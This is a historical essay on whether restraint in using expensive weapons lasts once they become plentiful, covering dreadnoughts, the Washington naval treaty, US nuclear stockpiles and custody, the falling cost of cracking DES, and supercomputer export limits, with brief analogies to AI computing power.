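Some historians doubt that wars before the French Revolution were very restrained. Black (2026), in *War, Power and the Enlightenment*, calls the idea of limited war in that period anachronistic. An officer with the Austrian army in 1742 described Prussian and Saxon troops in Moravia taxing towns on arrival, then pillaging and burning them as they left. French troops massacred and raped the inhabitants of the Dutch fortress town of Bergen-op-Zoom in 1747, and drunken British soldiers looted Cherbourg in 1758. Black suggests that the idea of a gentler age came partly from the absence of large, sustained wars in western Europe between 1764 and 1792.

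These cases show that limited wars were not humane. They are weaker evidence against the claim that governments had modest aims, since an army can burn a village during a campaign for a single province. The partition of Poland is stronger evidence. Russia, Prussia and Austria took about a third of its territory in 1772 and had divided the rest by 1795, mostly with armies of the old type. Such armies could destroy a state if its neighbours agreed on how to divide it.

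The claim that kings could not replace their armies is also too strong. Frederick the Great estimated that Prussia lost 180,000 soldiers in the Seven Years' War (1756–63), more than its entire army at the start. He kept finding recruits, with the help of British subsidies and money extracted from Saxony.

Chickering warns in *A Tale of Two Tales* that the contrast between old and new warfare relies heavily on the revolutionaries' own language and on writers such as Clausewitz, who were trying to explain why the French had beaten them. Later research has found more continuity between the two. Volunteers in the revolutionary armies deserted as often as the old professionals had, and the flexible tactics associated with the Revolution came from royal officers decades earlier. Caiani adds that compulsory service was not new and that the old monarchies' troops held out against France for most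 of a decade.

But Chickering finds it plausible that the most revolutionary thing about the French armies was their size. On this reading, patriotism may have done little for soldiers under fire, but it helped persuade them to enlist. With so many men available, desertion mattered less and commanders were readier to order massed attacks. This supports a narrower version of Clausewitz's argument, that generals were careful with soldiers who were hard to replace and became less careful when the supply grew.

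### The battleship race

HMS *Dreadnought* joined the British fleet in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns, compared with the usual four, and was faster than any earlier battleship. It made existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and all later ships of its type were called dreadnoughts. Germany had been building up its fleet since 1898 and began its first dreadnoughts in 1907. Both countries also built battlecruisers, which carried similar guns but had less armour to make them faster.

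| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an early dreadnought | £1.8 million | 37 million marks (£1.8 million) |
| Cost of a dreadnought from the last pre-war designs | £2.5–3 million | about 50 million marks (£2.4 million) |
| Annual naval budget, 1905 | about £33 million | about £11 million |
| Annual naval budget, 1914 | about £51 million | about £23 million |
| In service in August 1914 | 20 battleships, 9 battlecruisers | 13 battleships, 4 battlecruisers |

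Governments kept ordering dreadnoughts despite their cost. In 1909 the British Admiralty wanted six new ones, and the ministers most worried about spending wanted four. After a public scare about German shipbuilding, the government ordered eight and proposed new taxes to pay for them and for old-age pensions. Mid-sized powers bought dreadnoughts too. Brazil ordered some before Germany had finished its first, and Argentina and Chile then ordered their own.

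A shortage of money eventually slowed Germany's naval building, because Germany also had to pay for a large army. From 1912 it started about two large ships a year instead of four, and in 1913 it put its new money into the biggest peacetime expansion of its army up to then. The money it saved on ships also went to soldiers, which did nothing to make war less likely. Britain's naval budget for 1914 was still its largest ever in peacetime, although in the contest model a richer rival spends less when its opponent runs short of money.

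### Jutland and the fear of losing ships

Admirals were much more careful in using these ships than governments had been in buying them. A dreadnought took two or three years to build, and a mine or torpedo that cost a tiny fraction as much could sink it. In October 1914 a single German mine sank the new British battleship *Audacious*. That month the British commander, John Jellicoe, told the Admiralty that he would not follow a German fleet that turned away from him, because he would assume it was leading him over mines and submarines. The Admiralty approved. Kaiser Wilhelm II also restricted his fleet's operations after early losses.

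The two main fleets met only once, off Jutland in Denmark on 31 May 1916. Jellicoe had 28 dreadnought battleships and 9 battlecruisers against the Germans' 16 and 5. He twice caught the German fleet at a severe disadvantage, but it turned away both times. The second time, German torpedo boats attacked to cover the retreat, and Jellicoe turned his own battleships away from the torpedoes. None hit, but he lost contact and the Germans escaped overnight. Over 8,500 men died, but neither side lost a dreadnought battleship.

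The price of the ships is a poor explanation for the reluctance to risk them. The newest British battlecruisers at Jutland had cost at least as much as battleships of the same age, and their commander, David Beatty, used them aggressively. Britain lost three battlecruisers that day. The German commander, Reinhard Scheer, ordered his own battlecruisers to charge the British line so that his battleships could get away.

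In the Dardanelles campaign of 1915, Britain sent old battleships to attack Turkish forts and accepted that it would lose some, although each had cost around £1 million when new. It also sent the new *Queen Elizabeth*, but the Admiralty recalled her in May after a torpedo sank one of the old ships. Commanders cared about what they would lack if a ship sank, and its original price was a poor guide to that.

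Jellicoe also had a good strategic reason for caution. Britain was already blockading Germany from a distance, so a great victory would have added fairly little, while a great defeat might have exposed Britain to starvation or invasion. Jellicoe might have taken more risks with the same ships if Britain's position had been weaker.

Germany held back its battle fleet, its most expensive naval weapon, but used its much cheaper submarines with very little restraint. In July 1916 Scheer told the Kaiser that even a successful fleet battle would not force Britain to make peace, and recommended using submarines against British trade. From February 1917 German submarines sank merchant ships without warning, and by the end of the war they had sunk several thousand.

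Fear of loss probably restrains the use of computing power much less than it restrained the use of fleets. A battleship has to go near the enemy to be useful, whereas a chip that helps to plan an attack stays in a data centre and can be used again immediately. The chip's owner would have a similar reason for caution only if using it was likely to provoke an attack on the data centre or took chips away from more important work.

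### Capping the largest ships

The First World War ended Germany's challenge, but the United States, Britain and Japan were soon planning even larger battleships. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget in 1921. In the Washington Treaty of February 1922, these three countries agreed with France and Italy to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries agreed not to start building any for ten years. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships.

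Cost gave governments a motive to limit their navies, but it had also done so before 1914. Britain and Germany tried to negotiate a limit in 1912 and failed, largely because Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war. Winston Churchill, then Britain's navy minister, publicly proposed a pause in building, but Germany didn't take it up. By 1922 Britain was deep in debt, and the United States could outbuild everyone but Congress was reluctant to pay. The powers also settled some of their Pacific disputes at the same conference where they agreed to limit their navies. Large ships were easy to count and took years to build, so each government could expect to notice cheating before it became dangerous.

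The treaty limited the size of cruisers, which were smaller, faster warships, but not their number. No cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches. All five navies soon began building cruisers at or near that size, so the maximum became something like a standard design. Britain and the United States failed to agree on a limit to cruiser numbers in 1927. They and Japan set one in 1930, but their agreement left out most ships under 600 tons, and Japan designed torpedo boats to fit beneath that threshold. The boats carried so much armament for their size that one capsized in 1934.

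The shift to smaller ships offset only part of the saving. A British treaty cruiser cost about £2 million, against more than £7 million for each of the two battleships that the treaty allowed Britain to build in the 1920s. All three leading powers spent less on their navies in the middle of the decade than in 1921. A limit on the most expensive class can therefore save a lot of money even if rivals compete in other classes, but it is less reassuring if the danger lies in the cheaper classes or in a new one. The United States and Japan turned four unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, and both Japanese ones took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The treaty had expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the leading navies had gone back to building battleships.

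### Bloch's forecast

Ivan Bloch, a banker and railway financier from Russian-ruled Poland, argued in a six-volume study published in 1898 that war between the great powers had become impracticable. Soldiers with modern rifles could kill attackers at long range from behind cover, so armies would dig in and neither side could break through. He estimated that keeping ten million men in the field would cost about £4 million a day. He expected trade to collapse, food to run short, and governments that kept fighting to face revolution. He thought leaders who understood this would settle their disputes by arbitration.

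Bloch was right about much of this. The war that began in 1914 produced trenches, stalemate and hunger, and by the end of 1918 revolution had overthrown the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies. But the powers still went to war and fought for more than four years. By 1917 Britain alone was spending more than Bloch's £4 million a day, although prices had roughly doubled since he wrote. Governments borrowed, printed money, raised taxes and directed industry. As in 1793, what they could afford depended a good deal on how much they were willing to demand from their people.

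Bloch's forecast also assumed that leaders would expect the war he described. Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the German general staff, agreed in a 1909 essay that modern economies could not bear a long war. Bloch expected that burden to prevent war, but Schlieffen took it as a reason to win quickly. German war plans accordingly called for a rapid attack on France through Belgium. Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, feared that Russia's rearmament would leave Germany too weak within a few years and argued that war would be better sooner than later.

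## Did restraint with atomic bombs depend on their scarcity?

Atomic bombs are a better test than battleships of what happens when a costly weapon becomes plentiful, because battleships stayed expensive for as long as navies relied on them. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had very few. It built thousands in the 1950s, and by 2006, when North Korea carried out its first test, nine states had them.

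### Orwell's two predictions

George Orwell began his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb* by asking how hard the bomb was to make. He inferred from President Truman's remarks that it was extremely expensive and that only three or four countries had the industry to make it. He drew two conclusions from this, and either could be right without the other.

One was about the state's power over ordinary people. Orwell thought that ages in which the main weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while a cheap, simple weapon gives the weak a chance. Muskets had helped the American and French revolutions, but tanks and bombers favoured the state. Because the atomic bomb was so expensive, he expected it to leave "subject peoples and oppressed classes" with even less hope.

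The other was about war. Orwell expected two or three giant states to tacitly agree never to use the bomb on each other. Large wars might end, but an armed "peace that is no peace" would continue indefinitely.

The prediction about despotism has mostly been wrong. The United States, Britain, France and India all remained democracies after they built the bomb. Dozens of colonies became independent, and Algeria won its war against France two years after the first French nuclear test. Rebels with rifles could still win against a nuclear power that was unwilling to use its bombs. However, Orwell allowed for exceptions to his rule, and the bomb did concentrate one kind of power, since an American president can order a nuclear attack without asking Congress.

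In Orwell's prediction about war, the bomb's high price limits the number of owners to two or three, and each holds back because the others could retaliate. The owners could build bombs more cheaply without upsetting this arrangement, as long as nobody else acquired them. He also expected the owners to show no mercy to countries that couldn't retaliate, which in the first four years meant every country except the United States.

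### One owner and very few bombs

Having few atomic bombs did not make the United States government save them in 1945. The only two uses of the bomb in war came that August, when it was scarcest. The United States dropped both of the bombs it had ready, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and expected to have another later that month.

After the war the stockpile grew slowly. The United States had nuclear material for 13 bombs in 1947, but Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, notes that none was in a usable state and that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks to prepare. In 1946 Congress had given custody of the bombs to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, instead of the armed forces, partly because it feared that military control would lead to a thoughtless arms race.

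In July 1948, while the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin, defence officials asked Truman to transfer the bombs to them, and he refused. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, reproduces commission chairman David Lilienthal's account, in which Truman told the officials that "this isn't a military weapon" because its purpose was to kill women, children and unarmed people. He said this a year before the first Soviet test, so fear of Soviet nuclear retaliation cannot explain it.

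His armed forces were nevertheless planning to use the bomb early in any war with the Soviet Union. The TROJAN plan, in effect in early 1949, assigned 133 bombs to about 70 Soviet cities. The declassified stockpile totals are 50 bombs for 1948 and 170 for 1949, so the plan required most of the American stockpile, and perhaps more bombs than it held. A panel under the Air Force general H. R. Harmon estimated that a perfectly executed attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from taking parts of western Europe. The panel still favoured early use, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. The small stockpile limited what the planners could do, and they wanted a larger one. Burr suggests that the panel's finding may also have added to the pressure for a hydrogen bomb.

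### Why was there no preventive war?

The obvious time for the United States to destroy a rival's ability to build the bomb was while it had a monopoly. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found that the idea had serious support in the armed forces. In 1947 the board that evaluated the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll recommended being ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, agreed that the president should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. Some civilians had similar ideas, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, to prevent a later war in which both sides would use it.

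Truman rejected preventive war, and in 1950 the head of the Air Force removed General Orvil Anderson from command of the Air War College for publicly recommending it. Historians disagree about what held the government back. Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) considers many possible reasons. According to Blackwell's review, in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Quester's main answer is that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. That reluctance did not extend to a war already under way, since the United States had burned Japanese cities in one. Quester also doubts that a preventive war would have solved the problem permanently, which gave even a ruthless government a reason to hesitate.

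A more material explanation for American restraint is that the United States was too weak. It had few bombs, the Soviet army could overrun much of western Europe, and the Harmon panel didn't expect an atomic attack to win the war. Some officials also saw no need to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and the science administrator Vannevar Bush both expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years to catch up, rather than the four it took. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* describes them as outliers.

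These explanations imply different American policies once the United States had plenty of bombs. If weakness was the main obstacle, American policy should have become more aggressive in the early 1950s. It did somewhat, with talk of "rolling back" Soviet power. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs, and Soviet bombers could reach it only on one-way missions. But American conventional forces were still weak and took about two years to rebuild. By the end of 1954 the United States had over 1,700 warheads and had settled on an essentially defensive strategy. Weakness therefore explains American caution well in 1948 but poorly by 1954. But 1954 isn't a clean test of Quester's explanation, because by then the Soviet Union could have used its own bombs against America's allies.

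The Korean War, which began in June 1950, is probably the best evidence that scarcity itself could restrain use. American commanders had to consider whether bombs dropped on Korea would be needed for a larger war in Europe. But they also had few suitable targets, and allied governments strongly opposed atomic attacks, so it is hard to say how much scarcity contributed.

### When bombs became plentiful

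The stockpile figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | American warheads | Combined yield, in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.2 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 |
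| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 |
| 1959 | 12,298 | 19,055 |
| 1961 | 22,229 | 10,948 |

The U.S. stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and had fallen to 3,748 by September 2023 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024).

Building the enormous plants needed to make even one atomic bomb accounted for much of the weapon's cost and could be too expensive for most countries. Once the United States had those plants, each further bomb was cheap compared with the soldiers it might replace. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, relied on nuclear weapons partly to save money on conventional forces.

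*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) attributes much of the stockpile's growth to competition between the American armed services, each of which wanted its own nuclear role. The Army acquired atomic artillery, land mines and the Davy Crockett, a weapon light enough to fire from a jeep, with a range of at most four kilometres. In 1956 and 1957 one of its generals told Congress that the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons and that a field army might use 423 in a day of intense fighting. The Navy wanted nuclear torpedoes and depth charges. By the estimates in NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, warheads outside the long-range strategic forces rose from about a seventh of the stockpile in 1951 to more than half in 1959. A single state owned all of these weapons, but its armed services still competed to acquire them.

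American policy changed as the stockpile grew. Truman had said that the bomb was not a military weapon, but the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* of 1956 called for integrating nuclear weapons with the rest of the arsenal. It allowed their use even in operations short of general war, if the president agreed.

War plans grew to match. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the first unified American plan for nuclear war, which the Pentagon approved in late 1960. In a full-force first strike, the United States would send more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. One estimate put the deaths at 285 million. The planners wanted three 80-kiloton weapons for a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated. Eisenhower said the plan frightened him, and Army and Navy leaders also objected to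 it. Burr summarises the historian David Rosenberg's account, in which intelligence officers kept finding new targets, the Air Force used these to justify more weapons, and Eisenhower could not stop the process.

### More people who could fire

The American government also gave up civilian custody of most of its bombs. When Eisenhower took office, the Atomic Energy Commission held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs. When he left in 1961, there were some 18,000, and the armed forces held 90 per cent of them. Wellerstein finds no single decision behind the change. Truman sent some complete weapons to Guam in 1951, and Eisenhower approved a series of larger transfers. The Soviet bomb made speed seem more important, later civilian commissioners fought less hard to keep control, and new designs made it difficult to store the nuclear core separately. Wellerstein points out that engineers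 could have kept the cores separable if civilian custody had still been a priority.

Eisenhower went further in 1957 and authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him in certain emergencies. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, shows that these included a major conventional attack on American forces abroad, if the commanders could not reach the president in time. Eisenhower worried about delegating this power. He repeatedly tightened the wording to prevent use through accident or misinformation, and limited the full instructions to a handful of senior officers. Delegation increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war, as a new nuclear state would, but a count of nuclear states does not capture this.

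However, having many warheads did not lead the United States to use them. In 1958, when it had more than 7,000, some commanders wanted the option of using them against China if it blockaded the Taiwan Strait. The New York Sun, citing declassified Air Force documents, reported that Eisenhower ordered them not to. China had no bomb at the time, though its Soviet ally did.

### Why has nobody used one since 1945?

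The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel probably had one by the late 1960s, though it has never confirmed this. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Even as access widened, fewer countries built the bomb than could have. Germany, Japan and Sweden could have afforded it but chose not to build it, although they were much richer than several of the countries that did.

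Deterrence is the most obvious reason nuclear states haven't used their weapons on one another. As early as 1952, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, judged that exchanging nuclear attacks on cities would amount to national suicide for both sides. Missile submarines later made it even harder to destroy an enemy's weapons before it could strike back. Deterrence doesn't explain as well why nuclear states have accepted stalemate or defeat against countries without the bomb, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Each might have feared a response from the other superpower, but that seems a weak reason for never using even one small weapon.

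The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo also developed, as protest movements, governments without the bomb and some leaders' own convictions gradually made nuclear use seem illegitimate and officials stopped treating it as an ordinary option. Truman's refusal to treat the bomb like other weapons fits this account, as does the contrast with earlier military technology. Pauly (2010) observes in *Containing the Atom* that armies have consistently kept using new weapons after their first use in war, so restraint went against a strong precedent.

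Sceptics prefer to speak of a tradition of non-use, which they think leaders keep mainly because breaking it would damage their reputation and make it easier for others to use the bomb later. The difference matters in an emergency, when a leader might accept damage to their country's reputation but still refuse to do something they consider unthinkable. The two explanations are difficult to tell apart from the outside because both predict non-use in ordinary circumstances, and officials who privately rule out an option rarely record it. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) warns that neither the leading theories nor the histories fully explain what American leaders have done with nuclear weapons.

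The difficulty of obtaining fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, keeps terrorist groups and most governments from having a bomb. Making the material takes enrichment plants or reactors, which are hard to hide, and international inspectors can account for it by weight. This control has sometimes depended on force, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in 2025. But the difficulty of obtaining the material doesn't explain why governments that already have bombs don't use them.

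Luck has played some part in nuclear restraint. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships until another officer dissuaded him. In 1983 a Soviet duty officer correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Norris thinks it was fortunate that the Cuban crisis came before both superpowers had large forces ready to fire at short notice.

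The long record of non-use does not rule out a substantial risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be about 44 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would be about 8 per cent. The real risk has varied a great deal, but the record is much better evidence against a very high average risk than for a negligible one.

### Waltz against Sagan

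Two American political scientists, Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, long disagreed about whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes them more dangerous. In 1981 Waltz argued that a gradual spread might be better than none. He thought that leaders often start conventional wars because they hope to win with few losses, and that nuclear weapons make this hope very hard to sustain. In his view, even a small arsenal has this effect if the enemy doubts that a first strike would destroy every weapon. Waltz expected new owners to be cautious for the same reason as old ones, even if their leaders were brutal or reckless in other matters.

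Sagan replies that governments do not control their weapons as a single careful person would. Military organisations follow routines, protect their own interests and are more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war. They can also leave weapons vulnerable or allow accidents that no leader wants. New nuclear states may have weaker civilian control and less money for safety, and missiles from neighbouring countries may be able to reach them within minutes.

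The American record supports much of Sagan's account. Officers argued for preventive war, the services demanded far more weapons than they needed, and Eisenhower approved a war plan that alarmed him. The record also supports Waltz in one respect, since the presidents refused to attack. Sagan can answer that their refusal depended on civilian control, which a military government would lack.

India and Pakistan fought a limited war at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Waltz's side emphasizes that neither country let it become a full-scale war. Sagan's side points out that the bomb did not prevent the war and may have encouraged Pakistani officers to think they could seize territory safely. Both readings are reasonable, because deterrence may make deliberate large attacks less likely while giving leaders more confidence to start small ones. Each additional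 nuclear state also adds weapons that could be involved in an accident.

### What a digital capability lacks

Scarcity kept the first American war plans small. When it ended, restraint in building and deploying nuclear weapons largely ended too, but restraint in using them continued, first in a single country with thousands of bombs and then among nine nuclear-armed countries. This gives some support to the idea that voluntary restraint can continue after a technology stops being expensive. But only governments have owned these weapons, so the case cannot show how private owners would behave, and some of the conditions that helped are missing for AI and other digital capabilities.

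Each new bomb needs its own supply of uranium or plutonium, and no improvement in design has changed that. Chips are the nearest digital equivalent, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given task requires. It is also easier to threaten retaliation for a ballistic missile attack, whose launch point satellites can see, than for a cyberattack that passes through computers in several other countries.

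The nuclear taboo draws a clear line, and everyone would know if somebody crossed it, because a nuclear explosion in war is unmistakable. But an army can adopt AI gradually, first to sort photographs, then to suggest targets and later to choose them, without taking any single step that outsiders would notice.

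## What happened when earlier computing power and hacking tools became cheap?

Limits that depend on scarce computing power or secret programs should be harder to maintain than limits that depend on scarce fissile material, because computing power has been getting cheaper for decades and programs are easy to copy. Codebreaking machines, supercomputers, location tracking and one stolen hacking tool all started with few users and later spread to many more.

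### A key that only a rich agency could find

In 1977 the American government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a public method of scrambling unclassified data, and banks later used it for electronic transfers. The sender and the recipient share a secret 56-bit key. An eavesdropper who knows a little of the original text can try keys until one unscrambles the message to match it. There are 2^56 possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16, and on average an eavesdropper must try half of them to find the right one. That would take more than 1,100 years with one chip testing a million keys a second, but only ten hours with a million such chips.

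Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, cryptographers at Stanford University, proposed a machine of this kind in 1977 and estimated that it would cost $20 million. Diffie (1998) recalls in *Foreword to Cracking DES* that two years earlier he had first guessed $650 million for a machine that would take a week.

Other experts thought the danger was remote. The National Bureau of Standards, the agency responsible for DES, held a workshop in 1976. One participant estimated that a machine that found one key a day would cost $200 million, and said nobody would ever build it. Other participants claimed the cost would fall tenfold every five years. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) reports that the overwhelming majority of the scientists its staff consulted expected DES to be good enough for at least five to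 ten years.

The length of the key determined who could afford to read other people's messages, so many people suspected that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government, had kept it short. The Senate committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM, the designer of DES, that a reduced key was sufficient, but that IBM had made all the decisions itself. IBM's own explanation, which could be true alongside the committee's, was that its engineers needed 8 of the original 64 bits to check for errors (Landau, 2000, *Standing the Test of Time*).

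### The falling price of a search

Michael Wiener, an engineer at the Canadian company Bell-Northern Research, turned the rough estimates into a complete design in *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993), which specified a chip down to its individual logic gates. Each chip would cost $10.50 to make and test 50 million keys a second. A $1 million machine with 57,600 of them would find a key in three and a half hours on average. Wiener had no plans to build it, but he concluded that large governments were no longer the only ones able to search for DES keys, if they ever had been. Diffie repeats Wiener's remark that a director at Bell-Northern could have hidden the expense in his budget.

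The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, built a working machine in 1998 because officials were still claiming that the encryption standard DES was safe from attacks that try every possible key. The machine cost less than $250,000 and won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours. This was a little lucky, because at 88 billion keys a second it had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. In 2006, *Breaking Ciphers with COPACOBANA*, by Kumar, Paar and colleagues, described a machine that cost under $10,000 and used 120 cheap reprogrammable chips that anyone could buy.

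The last column of this table shows the price of enough hardware to find one key a day, which is each machine's cost multiplied by its average search time in days. Prices are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Machine | Cost | Average time per key | Hardware for one key a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's proposal | $20 million | 10 hours | $8.3 million |
| 1993 | Wiener's design | $1 million | 3.5 hours | $150,000 |
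| 1998 | EFF's machine | under $250,000 | 4.7 days | $1.2 million |
| 2006 | COPACOBANA | under $10,000 | under 9 days | $90,000 |

The cheapest machine that could find a key cost 2,000 times less in 2006 than in 1977. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 95. The remaining factor of about 21 comes from accepting a slower machine, which takes nine days to find a key instead of ten hours. The cost of acquiring a capability can therefore fall much faster than the price of computing if newcomers accept less speed than the original owners wanted.

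EFF's machine was worse value than Wiener's design, partly because Wiener assumed bulk production and left out about $500,000 of development costs. If the sceptic's $200 million was a fair price for 1976, the cost of finding one key a day then fell tenfold about every five and a half years until Wiener's design. The critics may therefore have been right about how fast the price would fall, even if the sceptic was right about the price in 1976.

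Methods improved as well as hardware. Cryptographers had known since 1980 that one huge calculation in advance could, in some circumstances, cut the cost of finding each later DES key from about $5,000 to about $10. An estimate of an opponent's capability based only on how many chips it had would have missed this saving.

For some purposes, privacy also mattered more than price. In 1997 volunteers found a DES key in five months by sharing the work among computers across the internet, and in 1998 another group took 39 days. Neither group had to buy the machines. But Diffie points out that an attacker who wants to read secret messages has to keep the search secret too, which is impossible on thousands of strangers' computers. Specialised chips were also far more efficient than ordinary workstations. Wiener calculated that $100,000 worth of these chips could do the work of 14 million workstations.

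### Longer keys, not continued restraint

The public record doesn't show who first owned DES-cracking machines or how carefully they used them. EFF called its machine the first *unclassified* one, and an intelligence agency that had built one earlier would probably not have announced it. Most DES messages were protected until the 1990s because few people could afford to search for the keys. According to Landau, mathematicians found two theoretical shortcuts, but DES was broken by faster and cheaper chips.

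Users regained protection by switching to stronger encryption. The first remedy was triple DES, which scrambles each message three times. Wiener recommended it as a fairly painless change. In December 2001 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, issued the Advanced Encryption Standard, with keys of at least 128 bits. According to NIST's *Commerce Secretary Announces New Standard for Global Information Security*, a hypothetical machine that could find a DES key every second would need about 149 trillion years to find one 128-bit key.

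Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the user's. A 128-bit key is slightly more than twice as long as a DES key, but searching for it takes almost five thousand billion billion times as long. Cheaper chips therefore helped defenders more than attackers once defenders used them to run longer keys, but few military capabilities can be defended against at such low cost.

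American policy slowed the switch to stronger encryption. The government had long pressed companies to use DES or something weaker, and until the end of 1996 it generally let them export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. EFF's machine could have tried every 40-bit key in under 13 seconds. EFF published its designs only on paper, because posting them on the internet might have broken the export rules. The government dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption in 2000. Those limits had restricted encryption while breaking it became cheap, and they did nothing to restrain attackers.

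The new standard came too late to protect messages that an eavesdropper had already recorded. Diffie also correctly expected people to keep using DES for decades because they had invested so much in it. In January 2026 Google's security company Mandiant released data that can be used to recover keys from an old Microsoft login system in under 12 hours, on hardware worth less than $600. The system relies on DES, and Mandiant hoped to embarrass organisations into abandoning it. The price isn't comparable with those in the table because it excludes the enormous earlier calculation that produced the answers the method looks up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Are Rainbow Tables Still Relevant in 2026?* explains that this method works only against certain weak systems, such as those where identical passwords always produce the same scrambled result.

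### Export limits that kept rising

The United States tried to keep supercomputers scarce because it worried that other countries would use them to design nuclear warheads, aircraft and submarines. Control was fairly simple until the 1990s because there were few supercomputers and American companies made almost all of them. Japan was the other main producer, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate sales.

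The rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure calculated from a machine's specifications rather than measured by running real programs. A computer rated above the threshold needed an export licence. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records how the threshold changed. From 1996 it depended on the destination, and the later figures here are for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

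| Year | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The licensing threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary machines kept reaching it. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer managed 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 reportedly followed the arrival of a new Intel chip. Without the increase, a common type of server with 32 of these chips would have needed a licence.

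An export-control threshold that stays fixed soon covers computers that nobody can control. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense, proposed a way to decide where to set the threshold. Under this approach, controls make sense only if an important military task requires high-performance computing, a country of concern has the skill and the will to carry out that task, and the government can in practice keep the necessary machines out of that country's hands.

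The third condition is that the computers can be controlled. A computer is hard to control if it is small and cheap, if thousands are already in use, if dealers sell it without the manufacturer's involvement, or if foreign companies make something as good. Buyers can also start with a modest machine and add processors later. The most powerful computer that is too hard to control sets a floor for export thresholds, and a threshold below that floor only inconveniences exporters. A control is useful for a particular military task only while the task needs more computing power than the floor. Goodman and colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach about 7,000 by 1997.

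By this standard, controls on one task after another became pointless. McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce figures from Goodman and colleagues for the computing performance needed for various military tasks. Designing a strike aircraft took 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, simulating a nuclear blast took roughly 10,000 to 21,000, and three-dimensional simulation for nuclear weapons took 46,000 to 76,000. The most demanding task on the list, processing signals from several lines of underwater sensors, started at 120,000. The 2002 licensing threshold was above all of these figures, so a civilian buyer in China could import without an American licence a machine powerful enough for almost anything on the list.

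The government didn't always apply the test before it raised the limit. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office complained that officials had based their decisions on the availability of computers, without working out which military uses mattered or how to prevent them. The rules never defined "controllable" or "widely available".

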